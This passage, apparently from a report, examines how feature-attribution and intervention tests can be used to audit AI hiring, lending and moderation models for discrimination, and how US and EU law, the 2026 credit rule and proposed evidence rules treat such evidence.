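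A larger α pushes the scores closer to zero, so the classifier has to rely more on the rest of the sentence. The paper reports that this made classifiers more sensitive to context. But *Reproducibility Report* (2021), a follow-up, reports that lower false-positive rates on New York Times articles came with poor detection of hate speech. The penalty can do harm where an identity term matters. For example, "vermin" may be an insult when it refers to a religious group but not when it refers to rats.

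Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested more broadly what identity-term scores are good for. They compared 16 variants of attribution methods on five language models and two collections of online comments. For each comment, they took the largest score, ignoring its sign, on any word referring to race, gender or religion. They compared it with the result of an intervention test that swaps those words:

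unfairness = |p(original) − average p(swapped versions)|

where p is the probability of the label that the model gave the original comment. For example, if a model is 70% sure that a comment about a Muslim neighbour is harmless, but 90% and 80% sure when the neighbour is Christian or Jewish, the unfairness is |0.70 − 0.85| = 0.15.

With a suitable method, the scores were good at finding individual comments with high unfairness. Occlusion worked best for BERT, an older language model, while gradient-based methods that measure only the size of a word's influence worked best for the newer Qwen3-4B. Methods that averaged positive and negative values within each word did much worse. Occlusion unsurprisingly did well, since removing a word is similar to swapping it. An auditor who can run the model on versions of a comment with the word swapped can measure the unfairness directly, without the scores.

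Wang and colleagues found the scores unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. One probable reason is that a model can respond less to identity terms and still make more unequal errors. These are their results for BERT on comments that mention Black or white people:

| Training | Accuracy | Average unfairness | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 3.2 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
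| Equal numbers from each group | 79.3% | 3.8 | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Extra copies with identity terms swapped | 76.8% | 0.5 | 5.9 | 18.5 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. Training on swapped copies removed most of the model's response to identity terms but nearly doubled the gap in missed hate speech. Someone comparing models by their identity-term scores would probably have preferred the model trained on swapped copies.

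The third use, penalising attribution scores during training, helped reduce bias. The penalty applies only to the listed words, so a classifier could still respond to a dialect or a reference to a mosque. The final check should therefore compare error rates by group as well as test the effect of swapping words.

### Paired prompts for large language models

An auditor of a hiring system built on a large language model can submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's name or pronouns. This intervention test has to allow for answers that vary between identical runs. Changing the name adds another source of variation, because a name may also suggest age, class or nationality.

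Suppose CVs with the name Emily lead to an interview 4 percentage points less often than the same CVs with the name Jack. If interview rates for names of the same sex have a standard deviation of 3 points, this pair is weak evidence that sex affects the interview rate. With 20 women's names and 20 men's names, the standard error of the average difference is √(3²/20 + 3²/20), or about 0.95 points, so an average difference of 4 points would be clear evidence. Changing pronouns instead of names avoids this problem, but the auditor also has to change every related clue. A CV that says "he" and lists captaincy of a women's football team is as unrealistic as the woman recorded as "husband" in the census data.

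Paired prompts show whether the name changes the answer, but not how. Attribution to internal features tries to explain this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's inner-layer values as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable topics or styles of writing. The effect of a feature on an answer is

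effect = log p(answer) − log p(answer with the feature set to zero)

Calculating this separately for thousands of features is slow, so researchers estimate it with integrated gradients, using zero as the baseline.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, applied this to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They asked it to assign a sex or race to names, where there is usually a right answer, and to occupations, where an answer reflects a stereotype. They then switched off the 100 highest-scoring features in each layer to try to make the model's answers about occupations more balanced without making it worse at recognising names.

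For gender, switching off the features that mattered for names reduced the measure of stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. This is a small improvement. If the model had labelled 90% of nurses as women, a 6.1% reduction would bring that down to about 89%. For race, the same approach reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%, but results varied by occupation, with answers becoming more balanced for engineers and less balanced for janitors.

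Switching off high-scoring features can also increase bias. When the task was to say which level of education each occupation needs, switching off the features with the highest attribution scores increased the measured bias by 75.5%, because the model's answers shifted heavily towards a bachelor's degree. Switching off features chosen by their correlation with the education labels reduced bias by 30.7%. Internal features therefore need an intervention test on the actual task, just as input features do.

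The features were also hard to interpret. Many of the highest-scoring ones responded to formal, technical or academic language rather than to mentions of a group. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates such language with particular groups. If so, an auditor who searched only for features labelled "woman" or "Black" would have missed these features.

### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

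When a language model explains why it rejected an applicant, the explanation is more generated text and isn't guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the decision. Suppose a model rejects Emily for "insufficient management experience" but accepts Jack, whose CV is identical except for the name. The stated reason may sound sensible, but it can't explain the difference, because both applicants have the same experience. Someone who read only Emily's rejection couldn't notice this.

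Wang and colleagues compared models' stated reasons with attribution scores on hate speech and found the stated reasons less reliable for detecting bias. They left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because attribution methods mostly traced those models' answers to the reasoning text rather than the original comment. A name in the prompt could therefore get a low score even if it influenced the answer through the reasoning. To test for this, the auditor should change the name in the original prompt, have the model write new reasoning, and compare the final decisions.

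## What discrimination law asks and where attribution bears on it

The tests described so far show how a model behaves. To win a discrimination case, someone has to connect that behaviour to what the law requires them to prove, which depends on the country and the type of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | How the defendant can respond | Most relevant technical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
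| US disparate treatment | Someone treated the claimant worse because of a protected attribute | Give a lawful reason, which the claimant then has to disprove | Flip rate when only the attribute changes |
| US disparate impact | A practice causes a substantial gap between groups | Prove business necessity, though the claimant still wins by showing a less discriminatory alternative | Selection rates, results of alternative models |
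| EU direct discrimination | Facts that suggest less favourable treatment on grounds of the attribute | Prove there was none, or rely on a specific exception | Flip rate, or reliance on a proxy that matches the group exactly |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Prove the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim | Selection rates, results of alternative models |

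### Disparate treatment in the US

Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, but it doesn't require hostility. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but the employer had still treated each woman according to her sex. A hiring model that takes sex as an input and scores women lower is open to the same objection, even if sex improves its predictions.

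A large attribution score for sex is mainly relevant to this kind of claim, because it suggests that the model uses the column. A flip test is stronger evidence and easier to explain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutor, alleging that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

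Some uses of a protected attribute are lawful, and the attribution baseline should then match the comparison the law makes. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age, but the system must not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. Suppose that group is applicants in their fifties, and that a model gives them 5 points more for age than the average applicant and gives those aged 62 or over 3 points more. If the baseline is the average applicant, the older applicants' attribution for age is +3, which looks harmless. The legally relevant baseline is applicants in their fifties, and against it the attribution is −2.

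Whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment is contested. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that uses protected attributes "or their proxies" to treat groups differently. Regulation B has been narrower since its 2026 amendment. A neutral criterion now counts as disparate treatment only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people based on a protected characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the amendment in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

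Attribution can show that a model relies on ZIP codes, but evidence of why the lender included them has to come from emails, design documents and testimony. If the model learned the association in training, perhaps nobody intended it. A lender that discovers the effect later and keeps the model may not have acted with intent either. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about state jobs, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it.

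### Does attribution supply a but-for test?

The usual causal test in US employment law is whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected attribute. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court described it as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't escape liability by pointing to another cause.

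The argument for using the but-for test on models is that "because of sex" is a causal claim, and a difference in outcomes can't establish causation by itself. Chien and colleagues call the inadequate treatment of causality a fundamental limitation of current fairness metrics. Changing the sex column and rerunning the model applies the but-for test directly to the model's decision. Attribution scores don't do this, as the example of two invented loan applicants shows. The lender approves anyone with a model output of at least 0.50.

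| Applicant | Output | Score for sex | Output when recorded as a man | But-for cause of refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 | No |
| Beth | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.51 | Yes |

Ana's score is ten times the size of Beth's, but only Beth would have got the loan if she had been a man. Ana might still have a claim if the lender also used the model's output to set her interest rate.

Attribution can also give credit to an attribute that fails the but-for test. Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone who is a woman or lacks a licence. A woman without a licence would still be rejected if only her sex or only her licence status were different, so neither is a but-for cause. Shapley values computed against a baseline of licensed men attribute the rejection equally to both.

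This is closer to the motivating-factor standard in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal employment statute, under which a claimant can also win by showing that sex was a motivating factor. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages. Federal age discrimination claims by private-sector employees require but-for causation. A Shapley value still isn't proof of a motivating factor, since it depends on the baseline and can be zero when effects cancel. Testing the model on licensed women would show more plainly that it penalises them for their sex.

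An intervention test has limits too, since it doesn't measure any effect that sex has had on the rest of the application. When a recruiter makes the final decision, a change in the model's output is a but-for cause of rejection only if it would have changed that decision.

### Disparate impact in the US

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. The claimant starts with outcomes, which courts typically assess using two measures, according to Chien and colleagues. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment guidelines, treats a gap as substantial if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. A significance test shows whether chance could easily have produced the gap.

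The measures can lead to different conclusions. If an employer hires 5 of 10 women and 7 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.71, but a gap this large could easily be chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 women and 5,200 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.96, yet chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Courts therefore generally want a gap that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

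An attribution score for sex contributes little here. Four of the rules from the hypothetical lender at the start of the report show why:

| Rule | Average score for sex, women / men | Women / men approved | Ratio | Claim it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0 / 0 | 50 / 70 | 0.71 | Impact |
| Payments | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Compensating | +0.1 / −0.1 | 70 / 70 | 1.00 | Treatment |
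| Lenient to men | −0.2 / +0.2 | 60 / 100 | 0.60 | Both |

Sex scores zero in both the hours rule and the payments rule, but only the hours rule produces a gap between men and women. A lender therefore can't rebut a disparate-impact claim by showing that sex scores zero.

The claimant must also show that a particular practice caused the gap, though Title VII allows a challenge to the whole decision process if its parts can't be separated. SHAP divides the gap among the columns, which might help either side in that dispute, but removing a column and recounting the decisions is better evidence of what the column does.

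If the claimant succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In age cases, a reasonable factor other than age is enough. A high attribution score for working hours shows that the model uses them, but not that they predict repayment or performance at work. Showing that they do requires data on what happened to people after the decision.

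### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even a necessary practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less effect on the protected group. In a 2022 class action against State Farm, homeowners alleged that the insurer's software subjected Black policyholders' claims to extra scrutiny. In their complaint, they asked whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the effect.

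Such alternatives often exist because many models can use features differently and still be about equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Chien and colleagues say investigators lack an efficient way to find them. Training one model with a fairness constraint may reduce accuracy, and searching through many models takes a lot of computation without guaranteeing the best result.

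Attribution can narrow the search. In the earlier example of a gap in repayment estimates, working hours contributed 0.10 of the 0.12 difference between men and women, so an engineer would try changing that column first. These invented results assume 1,000 applicants of each sex and 1,000 loans:

| Model | Women / men approved | Ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 416 / 584 | 0.71 | 50 |
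| Without working hours | 450 / 550 | 0.82 | 51 |
| Months in current job instead of working hours | 460 / 540 | 0.85 | 50 |
| Without working hours or income | 475 / 525 | 0.90 | 62 |

The third model is the strongest candidate because it narrows the gap with no apparent drawback. Attribution helped the engineer decide where to start, but only retraining could produce these figures. The engineer should confirm them on new applicants, because the results of the best of many models will be partly due to luck.

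The search requires data on applicants' sex, even if the final model never receives it. Scholars disagree about whether considering race or sex when designing a model is itself disparate treatment. This question is also part of the dispute over US credit rules.

### The 2026 credit rule

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that ECOA doesn't provide for this test. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

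The bureau explains its reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination only "on the basis of" listed characteristics, and the bureau does not read that phrase as referring to effects. The old rule rested entirely on congressional committee reports. The bureau also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race or sex when designing policies, and deters them from innovating.

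Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents pointed out that, shortly before Congress passed ECOA, the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. ECOA also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. Opponents added that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decisions.

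Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act is the hardest counterexample for the bureau. It forbids discrimination in home lending without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact. The bureau replies that the court barely explained this reading, and that the precedent it cited involved a statute with effects-based wording nearby, which ECOA lacks. The bureau's textual argument is therefore stronger than its opponents allow, but it isn't conclusive. The opponents have the better practical argument, because a model can learn a proxy that nobody chose, and a law limited to intentional discrimination may not cover it.

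The rule doesn't alter other statutes, so the position in December 2026 depends on the decision:

| Decision | Law | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII, federal age discrimination law | Available |
| Mortgages and other home loans | Fair Housing Act | Available |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | ECOA | Regulation B says no, but courts may disagree |
| Various, including lending | Laws of some states, such as New Jersey | Available |

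Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a law-firm article that supports the rule, warns lenders that much of the risk has moved to the states. A 2025 executive order goes beyond lending and tells federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. But fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

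Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

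### What 15 enforcement actions turned on

To see what evidence people use in practice, Chien and colleagues searched two legal databases for documents that mentioned algorithms repeatedly alongside discrimination or bias. They reviewed 88 results, some of them duplicates, and excluded cases where the algorithm was incidental. They added actions found through other search engines and government websites, including complaints that campaigners had filed with regulators. By May 2025 they had 15 actions. These are six of them:

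| Action | Main evidence or allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| iTutor, hiring | Software rejected women over 55 and men over 60 | Settlement |
| SafeRent, tenant screening | Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower credit scores, and the software undervalued vouchers that guarantee rent | $2.28 million settlement and changes to the software |
| Apple Card, credit | Regression analysis of lending decisions, and the bank's reasons in each disputed case | Regulator found no unlawful discrimination |
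| Navy Federal, mortgages | Racial gaps in public lending data | Pending in 2025 |
| Meta, housing adverts | Differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it | Settlement and a system to reduce the differences |
| Rite Aid, facial recognition | More false matches for women and for Black, Latino and Asian people | Five-year ban on using the technology |

The evidence in these six was mainly outcomes, error rates and explicit rules. The bank's reasons in the Apple Card investigation, such as income and missed payments, come closest to attribution. They were useful for individual complaints, but investigators needed the regression to address whether the lending policy as a whole disadvantaged women. The researchers acknowledge that the 15 actions aren't a representative sample. Many also ended in settlements, so courts often never ruled on the evidence.

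The researchers identify five gaps between this work and academic research, including the lack of efficient ways to find less discriminatory models. Another is what they call cascading bias, where one system's score becomes another's input. SHAP might show that a tenant-screening model relies heavily on credit scores, but it treats the credit score as a single column and doesn't show how an earlier model produced it, so an investigator would have to audit both models.

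They also want better ways to quantify disparate impact, and mention feature attribution and causal inference among the methods that might help. The other gaps concern data. Companies may withhold records or keep poor ones, so an investigator might have only a model's inputs and outputs, which rules out gradient methods. And records often omit race. In a case about insurance premiums, Allstate couldn't notify the members of a proposed class because it didn't record policyholders' race.

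### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known pending case, which involves several of these problems, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. A federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

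On 10 November, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data had no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The court has yet to rule, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

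Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence, because the reports come from people who are suing and most applicants for any job don't get it. A better comparison would use rejection rates by age group at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

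Attribution could show which parts of a CV raise or lower a score. An expert could test whether age affects the score by changing graduation years and rerunning the software. But neither would show that the software scored a particular applicant, or that a recruiter acted on the score.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

Direct discrimination under EU law doesn't require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, and that she didn't have to prove the employer was at fault. The court reasoned that only women become pregnant, which makes pregnancy a perfect proxy for sex. Weerts and colleagues argue that the same principle can apply to a combination of features a model has learned, if the model uses that combination and it is inseparable from a protected characteristic.

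The classification matters because a defendant can justify direct discrimination only in limited circumstances, such as some uses of age in employment. In 2011 the court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when accurate statistics supported the difference.

An imperfect proxy for a protected attribute can still lead to a finding of direct discrimination if it was used because of that attribute. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court said this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. Attribution might show that a lender's model relies on whether applicants live in a similar district, but showing why the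 lender used that information would require other evidence.

Claimants can use statistics to show indirect discrimination, but EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap too small on its face, but said that a smaller gap that persisted for a long time could also be evidence. An auditor should therefore report selection rates for several years.

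Opacity can help the claimant. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average, and employees couldn't tell how their employer calculated pay supplements. The court held that when a pay system is wholly opaque and there is such a gap across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. An employer with an opaque model might offer attribution scores as proof. A near-zero score for sex would not be enough, because the employer would still have to justify any proxies the model uses.

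## Attribution results in court and in reasons given to applicants

An employer that offers attribution scores as proof is using them for a different job from the one engineers give them.

| | Engineer | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a lead to test | Decide whether someone has proved a claim |
| Cost of a false alarm | An afternoon of testing | A wrongful finding of discrimination |
| Choice of method | Free, and easy to change | The expert has to justify it |
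| People involved | Colleagues who want the same answer | Opponents who want different answers |
| Model | The current one, which the engineer can alter | The version that made the decision |

Suppose only 40% of the models that an attribution test flags rely on sex. The flag would still be useful to an engineer, who can confirm or rule out that reliance with a flip test the same day. A claimant in a US civil case has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The flag alone would not meet that standard, though it could add weight to other evidence.

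An engineer who finds SHAP scores hard to read can switch to LIME without telling anyone, but an expert witness who tried five methods and reported only the one that favoured the client should expect questions about the other four.

Courts also care about how each side got its evidence. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua point out in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* that European procedure aims to give both parties a fair chance to present the facts. The other side can therefore object to a lender's causal finding, even a correct one, if only the lender may run the model it came from.

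The model version matters because lenders retrain their models. If a lender refused Ms Novak in March based on version 12's output of 0.35, and version 15 gives her 0.52 in October, attribution scores from version 15 can't explain the refusal.

A court may also need a comparison that attribution methods don't provide. Besides the usual but-for test, which changes the protected attribute, Binkyte and colleagues propose asking whether the outcome would have been different without the algorithm. Suppose being a woman lowered the chance of a loan by 12 percentage points when loan officers decided, and lowers it by 8 points now that a model does. The model has reduced the disadvantage by 4 points, which matters when a court considers the lender's decision to adopt it, but women may still have a claim over the remaining 8 points. Attribution scores describe only the model, so this comparison needs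 the officers' past decisions and some assumptions about what caused them.

### A SHAP analysis under Rule 702

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judging whether a method is reliable: whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance in the field. Judges can weigh these factors flexibly.

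Consider an expert who wants to testify that a lender's model penalised women because of the sex column, on the strength of SHAP scores.

The statement "the score for sex was −0.03 against this baseline" is true by definition if the software calculated it correctly. But the claim "the model penalised women because of the sex column" could be false, and a flip test can check it. An expert who has the model but hasn't run that test will struggle to justify leaving it out.

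**Error rate.** A judge should worry about how often the expert's rule (for example, "a gap of more than 0.02 between the groups' average scores means the model relies on sex") gives the wrong answer. This is different from the sampling error of a SHAP score, which is easy to estimate. There is no general figure for how often such rules are wrong, but the expert could estimate one for this case by training 40 models on the lender's data as it stands and 40 more after shuffling the sex column, then using flip tests to confirm that only the unshuffled models rely on sex. If the rule flags 36 of the models that rely on sex and 6 of those that don't, the false-alarm rate is 15%. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

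No official standard specifies which baseline to use or how to fill in absent features. An expert could follow Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, but it comes from a survey article and isn't binding. Choosing the settings and writing them down before seeing any scores is probably the best substitute.

SHAP does well on peer review and general acceptance, because its mathematics is published and it is widely used. Acceptance counts for more in states such as New York, where general acceptance in the field is the main test for admitting scientific evidence. But data scientists accept SHAP as a way to describe a model, which doesn't mean they accept it as proof of discrimination. The opposing side can also cite published work on SHAP's failures, including the impossibility theorem.

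A judge can admit part of the analysis and exclude the rest. The judge might let the expert list the features that contributed most to Ms Novak's output, compared with approved applicants, but not conclude that her sex caused the refusal. In *Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. Inferring a cause from a SHAP score leaves such a gap unless an intervention test supports the inference.

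### Proposed Rule 707 on machine output

Rule 702 covers experts, but it is much less clear what happens when a lender's branch manager testifies that the compliance dashboard showed no effect of sex. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The same gap would make it easier for the lender to introduce the manager's testimony.

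The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, a party offering machine output without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and accepted public comments from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. It received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

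Some critics thought the draft rule was too broad. An association of trial lawyers warned that it could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others feared that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 is already sufficient and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. Others objected that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, since a rule that adds requirements can hardly make such evidence easier to admit.

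On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft and chose to have technology experts examine it in the autumn rather than seek a new round of comment. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees the rules, took no further action on it at its June meeting. Under the revised text (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), the side offering the output would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

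The revision also replaced "machine-generated" evidence with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", where artificial intelligence means a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A SHAP chart is arguably none of these, because it is arithmetic on a model's predictions. The lender could argue that the rule covers the model's output but not the chart explaining it. It would be odd to test the prediction but not its explanation, and the committee could prevent this by adding a sentence to its note.

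A party might also offer attribution results to support other AI evidence, especially when its model is opaque. The draft note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its method unproven. A saliency map doesn't fill that gap well, because showing that a face-matching system's result depended on the eyes doesn't show that it matched the right person. The note's alternative is far more useful to a court. It allows an expert to describe the training and present validation studies that show a low error rate.

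Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee considers the present rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin argues that the hearsay framework, including its exceptions, is well suited to separating AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude. For the branch manager, both approaches would probably have the same practical effect, since the lender would need to call someone who understands the dashboard.

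AI evidence can still be hard to test after a court admits it. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ asks whether anyone can meaningfully do so at trial if there is no expert to question. The draft note acknowledges the problem and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule on fabricated evidence. Rule 707 remains a draft, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect until more than three years after May 2026. Until then, the draft note is a fair guide to what a careful judge might ask about any AI evidence, and Proskauer advises litigators to have validation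 and explainability material ready.

### Explanations between opposed parties

Rules for admitting evidence depend on someone being able to tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one. Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on whether this is possible for post-hoc explanations, which are computed from a finished model and include SHAP, LIME and saliency maps.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) start from the relationship between the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it. An engineer debugging a model wants an accurate explanation of it, but a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant cares more about avoiding a lawsuit, and the lender also chooses the model, the attribution method and the settings.

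Different attribution methods, baselines and parameters give different scores for the same decision, and there is usually no agreed standard for calling any of them false. A lender, or anyone else who controls a model, can therefore choose an explanation that makes the model look harmless without saying anything demonstrably untrue.

An examiner needs access to the model to check a lender's explanation, but with that access the examiner can test the model directly and doesn't need the explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the aims of transparency laws, and that other mechanisms would often work better.

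Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, reach a narrower conclusion from EU law. They ask whether such explanations could supply the facts a claimant needs to start a discrimination case, and argue that the methods can't guarantee the insights they produce. They accept that the methods are often useful, but not as the only safeguard for high-stakes decisions. One reason is that proxies, as discussed earlier, can produce a gap between women and men even when every score for sex is zero.

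The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that their argument depends on who chooses the model version, baseline, method and software. Suppose a court orders the lender to hand over the version of the model that made the decisions, and the two sides' experts agree on the rest before either sees a score. Each side can then rerun the other's calculation, and neither can choose settings to get the result it wants. Courts already handle partisan experts through disclosure and cross-examination instead of excluding every method that leaves room for judgement.

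Attribution is still useful when the claimant's expert has access to the model. A model with 400 columns has 79,800 pairs of columns, and an expert with a limited budget has to decide which to change first. Attribution scores are a sensible way to choose, and the expert can compute them without relying on the lender. Engineers use attribution in the same way, and in litigation the intervention tests provide the evidence.

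The reply helps only people who can access the model, not an applicant who receives a letter and has no expert, no court order and no idea what the lender left out. For that applicant, Bordt and colleagues are largely right, and the law has responded by imposing duties on the lender.

### Reasons owed to a refused applicant in the US

ECOA entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant wouldn't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The 2026 rule on disparate impact couldn't abolish the duty to give reasons, because Congress wrote it into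 the statute.

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a points-based system, and they amount to two baselines. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 128 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Just passed (average) | Shortfall | All applicants (average) | Shortfall |
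|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 35 | 10 | 28 | 3 |
| Income | 30 | 33 | 3 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 17 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 130 | 40 | 140 | 50 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name payment history and existing debt with one baseline, and income and payment history with the other. Both letters would follow an accepted method. Because the credit score is a sum of points, each shortfall equals the applicant's SHAP value for that factor against the same baseline, with the sign reversed.

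For a model that doesn't add up points, the commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar. SHAP with one of these baselines is a natural candidate, but the lender should check that it qualifies. A reasonable check is to set each factor stated in the letter to the baseline applicants' values and confirm that the output rises more than when an omitted factor is changed the same way. If two factors are redundant, as in the earlier max example, the lender has to change them together.

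The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a complex algorithm is no excuse for vague reasons, and that a lender can't just tick the nearest item on a sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should first check its status. That status makes little difference to lenders, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and it has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

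The applicant can't tell from the reasons how to get a loan. Someone who raised their points for payment history and existing debt to the level of applicants who barely passed would gain 35 points and reach 125, still three short of passing.

### Reasons owed in the EU

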